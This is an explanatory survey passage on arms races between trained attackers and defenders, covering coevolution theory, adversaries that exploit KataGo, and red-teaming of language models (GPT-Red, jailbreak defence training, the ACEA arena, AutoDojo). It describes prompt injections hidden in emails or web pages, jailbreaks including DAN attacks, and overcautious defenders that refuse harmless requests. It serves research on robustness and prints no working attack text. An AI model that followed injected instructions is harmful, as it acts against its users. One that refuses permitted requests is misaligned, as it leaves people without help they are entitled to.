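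Random opponents also did badly in practice, in Othello experiments cited by Simione and Nolfi. Players trained against them were much weaker than players trained with a variant of MaxSolve. Random opponents are a fair sample if the goal is a good average result against all possible strategies, but in Reciprocal LeadingOnes a player can have a nearly perfect average and still lose every game against an expert.

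The proof guarantees success only for populations of more than 10¹¹ × n log n strategies per generation, or over 60 trillion for 100 challenges. Benford and Lehre's experiments used between 100 and 10,000 strategies. On six games, including tic-tac-toe, their algorithm beat seven others, and the new mutation rule reduced the average number of games needed in every case, for example from 106,000 to 55,300 for Reciprocal LeadingOnes. The best of the more conventional algorithms, including Rosin and Belew's, used archives, but they also combined parts of different parents, so the archives may not explain their success.

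Benford and Lehre (2025), in *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, prove a weaker result that holds for every game of this type. For a game with n positions, the algorithm very probably finds an optimal strategy within n^O(s) games. Here s, which they call switchability, is the number of particular moves players must make to ensure the game reaches a given position. It matters because selection can improve the move only at positions that games reach. In a version of Nim where players remove up to k items from one pile, s is at most 1, and the bound is proportional to (kn)⁵ log² n. For Chomp, in which players take bites out of a rectangular board, the bound grows faster than any fixed power of n.

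These bounds are probably far above the time actually needed, and a standard calculation that works backwards from the end solves the same games in time proportional to n. Benford and Lehre present the result as a first step towards understanding coevolution, not as a practical method. The games are simple, but even in a version of Nim with seven positions, they found three strategies that beat one another in a circle, whoever moves first. They also report an earlier proof that no algorithm that keeps only one individual between generations can efficiently solve certain symmetric games, although one that keeps a population can.

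Another question is whether a population without an archive will keep a good strategy once it has found one. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, answer it for populations of predators and prey. Let γ be the share of all predator-prey pairs in which both individuals play the equilibrium, and let q be the chance that mutation changes neither member of a selected pair. For one common type of algorithm, the share will stay above γ for a time that grows exponentially with population size, provided that

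q > 1/(3√γ − 2γ)².

If three quarters of each population play the equilibrium, γ is 9/16, and q has to be above 64/81, or about 79%. For strategies written as long bit strings, this allows about one changed bit in every eight or nine offspring. If γ is a quarter or less, the right-hand side is at least 1, and the formula gives no guarantee, however rare mutations are. If selection compares two candidates from each population and q is below a quarter, the equilibrium soon almost disappears. Lehre (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, had already found a mutation rate above which a similar algorithm needs exponential time on any problem.

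A low mutation rate can therefore partly replace an archive, but it slows the search for new strategies. The guarantee applies only to strict equilibria, where a player who switches to any other strategy does worse. Matching games and rock-paper-scissors have no such equilibrium, because their only equilibrium is a mixture in which every move does equally well.

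## Attackers and defenders trained against each other in AI

AI developers now set up arms races on purpose. In self-play, a system trains against copies or past versions of itself, or against an opponent that is also learning. In adversarial training, developers collect inputs that make a system fail and train it to handle them. If they also train a second system to find such inputs, and keep training both, the attacker and defender coevolve, though through small adjustments to neural networks instead of mutation and reproduction.

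Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the defender do something its developers want to prevent. When measured against the current defender, this rate is the attacker's instantaneous fitness, and one minus the rate is the defender's. Like a predator's catch rate, it is ambiguous, since a rate of 5% can mean a strong defence or a weak attacker.

### Go programs and the opponents that beat them

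Self-play seemed likely to produce reliable systems in the board game Go, because both players are always trying to beat each other and idealised versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo frozen while the adversary played against it, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game to KataGo at full strength and have little to learn from, so the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and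 moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, meaning without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that blocked the adversary's strategy, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

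A second adversary, trained against the protected version of KataGo with 14% of KataGo's training computation, also beat the ordinary version. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The second adversary wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring. Wang and colleagues call this attack "cyclic" because of the shape of the stones, not because it involves cycling between strategies.

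The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. It resembles Miconi's imaginary individual Z, which beats the best player and loses to everybody else. On average, KataGo plays far better against people than any professional does, yet the second adversary's results show that its exploitability with 4,096 steps of search was at least 0.946 out of a possible 1, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

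Wang and colleagues point out that this result conflicts with the spinning-top picture, in which Go is expected to become more transitive as skill increases. If every result were certain and professionals beat the adversary as amateurs do, then KataGo, the professionals and the adversary would form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and the Nash equilibrium would use each of them a third of the time. Nash clustering would put the adversary in the top cluster and the amateurs who beat it in the next one down. How narrow the top of the game looks therefore depends on whether the sample of strategies includes opponents trained to exploit the best player.

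Self-play probably didn't expose the weakness because KataGo's opponent was always a copy with the same weakness. Neither copy attacked rings, so misjudging them rarely led to a loss. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which also learned by self-play, lost 6.1% and 3.5% of their games to the second adversary, even though it had never trained against them. A human expert who studied the adversary's games learned to beat several Go programs without a computer's help. Testing these programs against each other would therefore not have revealed their shared weakness.

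### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack in progress. By May 2023, Wang and colleagues' second adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network that used 32 steps of search. They then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 steps.

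Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, attacked later versions. An adversary using a new strategy without rings won 91% of its games against a network from December 2023 that used 512 steps of search. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training the network. Another adversary used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, even when the network used 65,536 steps of search.

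They also ran their own arms race for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new defender. Afterwards, they played every adversary against every defender, as in a master tournament.

Both sides made historical progress. With at least 16 steps of search, each defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. Adversaries also beat earlier defenders. The defenders' success against old adversaries is less surprising because their training data, like an archive, still included games from every previous round.

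The defenders' progress did not extend to new opponents. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the final defender, starting from an early version of the 2022 adversary and without access to the intermediate defenders. After training with less than 5% of the defender's computation, it used another variant of the ring attack to win 81% of its games against the defender with 512 steps of search. People find the variants about equally easy to counter, but the defenders had learned to counter particular rings rather than a general rule.

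However, the defence made attacks harder. When the final defender used 4,096 steps of search, the new adversary won only 4% of its games and stopped improving. The adversary of 2022 had won 97% against the original KataGo at that setting. The last adversary of the nine-round race won 42% of its games against the final defender at 65,536 steps. A win rate below half does not by itself establish positive exploitability, but it is remarkable that such a weak player won so often against such a strong program.

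Judging defenders only by their current opponents would also have been misleading. The adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the defenders they trained against, so those defenders looked robust, but the last adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues infer that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that these defenders were no more robust than the others.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached top human level but still lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. This suggests that the weakness comes from self-play or from neural networks in general. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against known ones.

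Later work has reduced the problem but has not shown that it is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduces a network with some transformer layers that loses to the 2022 adversary much less often. But that adversary is fixed, so the result does not show how the network would do against one trained to beat it. According to the KataGo project's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix particular blind spots was continuing through 2025.

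In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin had a two-stone handicap in the deciding game, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The players mostly competed for territory, with no fierce fighting in the middle of the game. The match is therefore evidence of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human in ordinary play, but it provides little evidence of how exploitable KataGo is.

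### GPT-Red and its many defenders

Language models also face attackers. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model's developers want it to refuse.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. Each round of training works as follows:

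1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender leak data. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn no reward.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
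5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published safety training run.

Wallace and colleagues studied the race in smaller experiments. The attacker's success rate against one defender rose and fell repeatedly, dropping when the defender learned to resist a strategy and the attacker moved on to another. The researchers consider this pattern healthy. More complex attacks tended to appear later in training, which fits escalation, but the success rate measures only local progress. The robots that cycled between chasing and waiting also produced scores that rose and fell.

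Comparing saved versions is more informative. The researchers tested attackers from different points in training against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly all of them, so they had made historical progress and had not merely adapted to the latest defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

Wallace and colleagues tested the defenders on prompt injections that were not used in training. They compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model instructed to attack, the same kind of model with the ability to test its drafts on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, with almost no reversals along the way. This is the study's best evidence that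 a learning opponent produces more progress than a fixed one. However, it covers only one kind of prompt injection, and an average over several tests can rise while resistance to a particular attack declines.

In the first experiments, each attacker faced a single defender and often settled on one narrow type of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore moved to many defenders with different strengths, so that no single strategy would work on all of them. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, and the researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender. The test shows that varied opponents produce varied attacks, but because the defenders were not learning, it does not show that the variety would last through a long arms race.

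The finished GPT-Red found more successful attacks than people had in the same scenarios in a 2025 competition. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole sets of tasks from training, including all programming tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Separately, GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and its success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack people had written for the 2025 competition.

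These results show absolute progress against fixed tests and provide some evidence of global progress. But most of the test attacks came from GPT-Red, which also supplied the training attacks. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so testing it on GPT-5.6 is like having a Go adversary from one round play the next round's defender. The defenders in Tseng and colleagues' experiment usually won such games, then lost to an adversary trained against them. A comparable test here would involve freezing GPT-5.6, training a new attacker against it, and measuring how much computation the attacker needs to succeed. Without that test, the study cannot detect weaknesses that GPT-Red never learned to exploit. GPT-5.6 is also more capable than its predecessors, so some of its advantage may not come from this training.

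Wallace and colleagues expect a self-reinforcing cycle in which training against more robust models produces stronger attackers. The cycle can work only while some attacks succeed, because otherwise the two sides may disengage.

### Defenders that refuse everything

A defender can avoid every jailbreak by refusing every request. Its attack success rate would be zero, although it would be useless. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, prevented this by mixing harmless requests into the training. Their defender's reward for a harmful request is 1 − A, where A is a score between 0 and 1 for how far its response helped the attacker. For a harmless request, the reward is H, a score for how helpful the response was. This invented example shows the effect when half the requests are harmless:

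| Defender | Reward on harmful requests | Reward on harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Refuses everything | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Tells them apart | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The researchers trained the two sides in turn, ten steps at a time, with one side frozen while the other learned. For each request, the algorithm generates a group of attempts and compares them with one another. An attempt with reward r receives the value

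(r − μ)/σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training encourages attempts with positive values and discourages those with negative ones. If an attacker makes four attempts and one succeeds completely, the successful attempt gets about 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, σ is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the group.

Attackers often fail completely at the start, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a good one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated if both models started untrained, so they trained the attacker alone before the race began. When they skipped this step, the average success rate of fixed attacks on the finished defender rose from 21.8% to 32.1% on one test and increased on the three others. They ran each version only three times and the results varied widely, so the size of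 the benefit is uncertain.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their defenders with those from two earlier methods that started from the same small language model. In Self-RedTeam (2025), a single model alternates between attacking and defending. AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), trains a separate model for each role. The first three columns of results show how often fixed sets of attacks succeeded, and the last two show how often the defender answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

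| Training method | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | XSTest harmless requests | WildJailbreak harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, smaller attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
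| Bullwinkel and colleagues, larger attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

All the methods made absolute progress on these tests. AdvGame produced the most robust defender, but it refused nearly a fifth of the harmless XSTest requests. Training against a larger attacker made Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender more robust but also made it refuse more often, so the helpfulness reward reduced overcautious behaviour without eliminating it.

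During training, both sides' rewards fluctuated and then settled after about 500 steps. The settling could mean that the defender had become robust to every attack, but the attacker had also narrowed its attacks to a few types. Two recent techniques for keeping its output varied did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrowing is why the defender did relatively badly on the DAN attacks, which differ in style from those it trained on. If so, both sides had overspecialised, which one could not tell from the reward curves alone.

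Fixed tests are also limited because their attacks were written before the defender existed. The AdvGame paper therefore also tests its defender against three published attack methods that adapt to the particular defender, and the defender was considerably more robust to them than the comparison models were. This is a better estimate of global progress, although the methods were run with standard settings and no new attacker was trained specifically to beat the finished defender. None of the three methods' results includes a test of the final defender against saved attackers from earlier in training, which would show whether it had forgotten anything.

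### An arena for any attacker and any defender

Researchers who train an attacker and a defender together usually test them against opponents of their own choosing. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents an arena where anyone's attacker can be tested against anyone's defender. The systems only have to exchange messages in a standard format, and their owners need not reveal how they work. In each round, the attacker writes a message. The defender can block it, rewrite it or let it through to a third system, the target, and can also filter the target's reply. A language model then scores the exchange. The target holds invented secrets, so the scorer can check an apparent leak against a known list.

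ACEA measures the strength of an attack separately from the success of the defence. When a defender blocks a message, the arena still records how the target would have responded, but does not deliver the response. It also records whether the defender or the target stopped each attack. In one 30-round run, a minimal defender had a perfect defence rate without blocking anything, because the target refused every attack by itself.

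Shen and colleagues tested one attacker against four defences and four targets, usually for 30 rounds per combination. The weakest defence let 70% of attacks succeed with one target and none with another. Three repeats of one combination gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If every round independently had the average 13% chance of success, 30 failures in a row would happen about 1.4% of the time, so chance in individual rounds probably doesn't explain all the variation between runs. One possible reason is that the attacker receives suggestions based on earlier rounds, so an early success can help later attempts.

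The researchers conclude that a defence's design matters more than the size of its language model, because their strongest defence worked equally well with a large model and a small one. But the attacker almost never beat either version, so the scores could not have shown a difference.

A single match in ACEA measures local progress, and the arena does not train the systems' networks. ACEA would be more useful for testing many attackers against many defenders, including versions saved at different dates. Researchers could then fill in a payoff matrix and look for cycles and forgotten abilities. The published experiment has only one attacker, so it cannot show whether two attackers do best against different defenders. Shen and colleagues also warn that ACEA's reports do not show when a pair has stopped improving.

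### When the defence stops moving

During training, each side can respond to the other. After release, a model usually stays the same until the next version, while attackers can study it for as long as they like. A population that cycles in a matching game still wins half its contests, but if it stops at any point in the cycle, an adaptive opponent will beat it every time. The average success rate during training is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist attacks after release, when exploitability matters more.

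Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success. Other people may then be able to reuse the successful attack, as the expert did with the ring attack after learning it from the adversary's games.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on released models. At most 0.2% of 50,000 attempts with a fixed method succeeded, while attacks that adapted to the model succeeded far more often. The overall success rate fell from 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for the next minor version, Fable 5.1. The success rate of the cheapest kind of attack rose from 0.42% for Fable 5 to 7.63% for Fable 5.1.

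Attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, partly because Fable 5.1 refused less often. It answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. One adaptive method had a success rate of 8.75% against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5, but among prompts that the models answered, the rates were 12.1% and 9.7%, which are proportionally much closer. Refusals did not explain the increase for the attacks that needed the fewest resources, and the study treats that increase as a real loss of robustness. Later versions of a defence can therefore lose abilities that earlier ones had.

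*AutoDojo* (2026) examines whether developers can avoid this problem by training a detector on the attacks that defeated it. Its automated attacker searches for attacks that beat whatever defence is in place, so when the detector improves, the attacker searches again for something the new version misses. The benchmark counts a single success as enough to show that a realistic attacker can break a defence. That is a reasonable test of the worst case, but it does not measure how much longer attackers need to beat the improved detector, which is where progress would appear.

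The strongest defences in *AutoDojo*'s tests restricted where an AI agent could get the information it uses in its actions, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. An instruction hidden in a web page could not, for example, supply the address for a payment. These restrictions remove some of the attacker's options, however the attack is worded.
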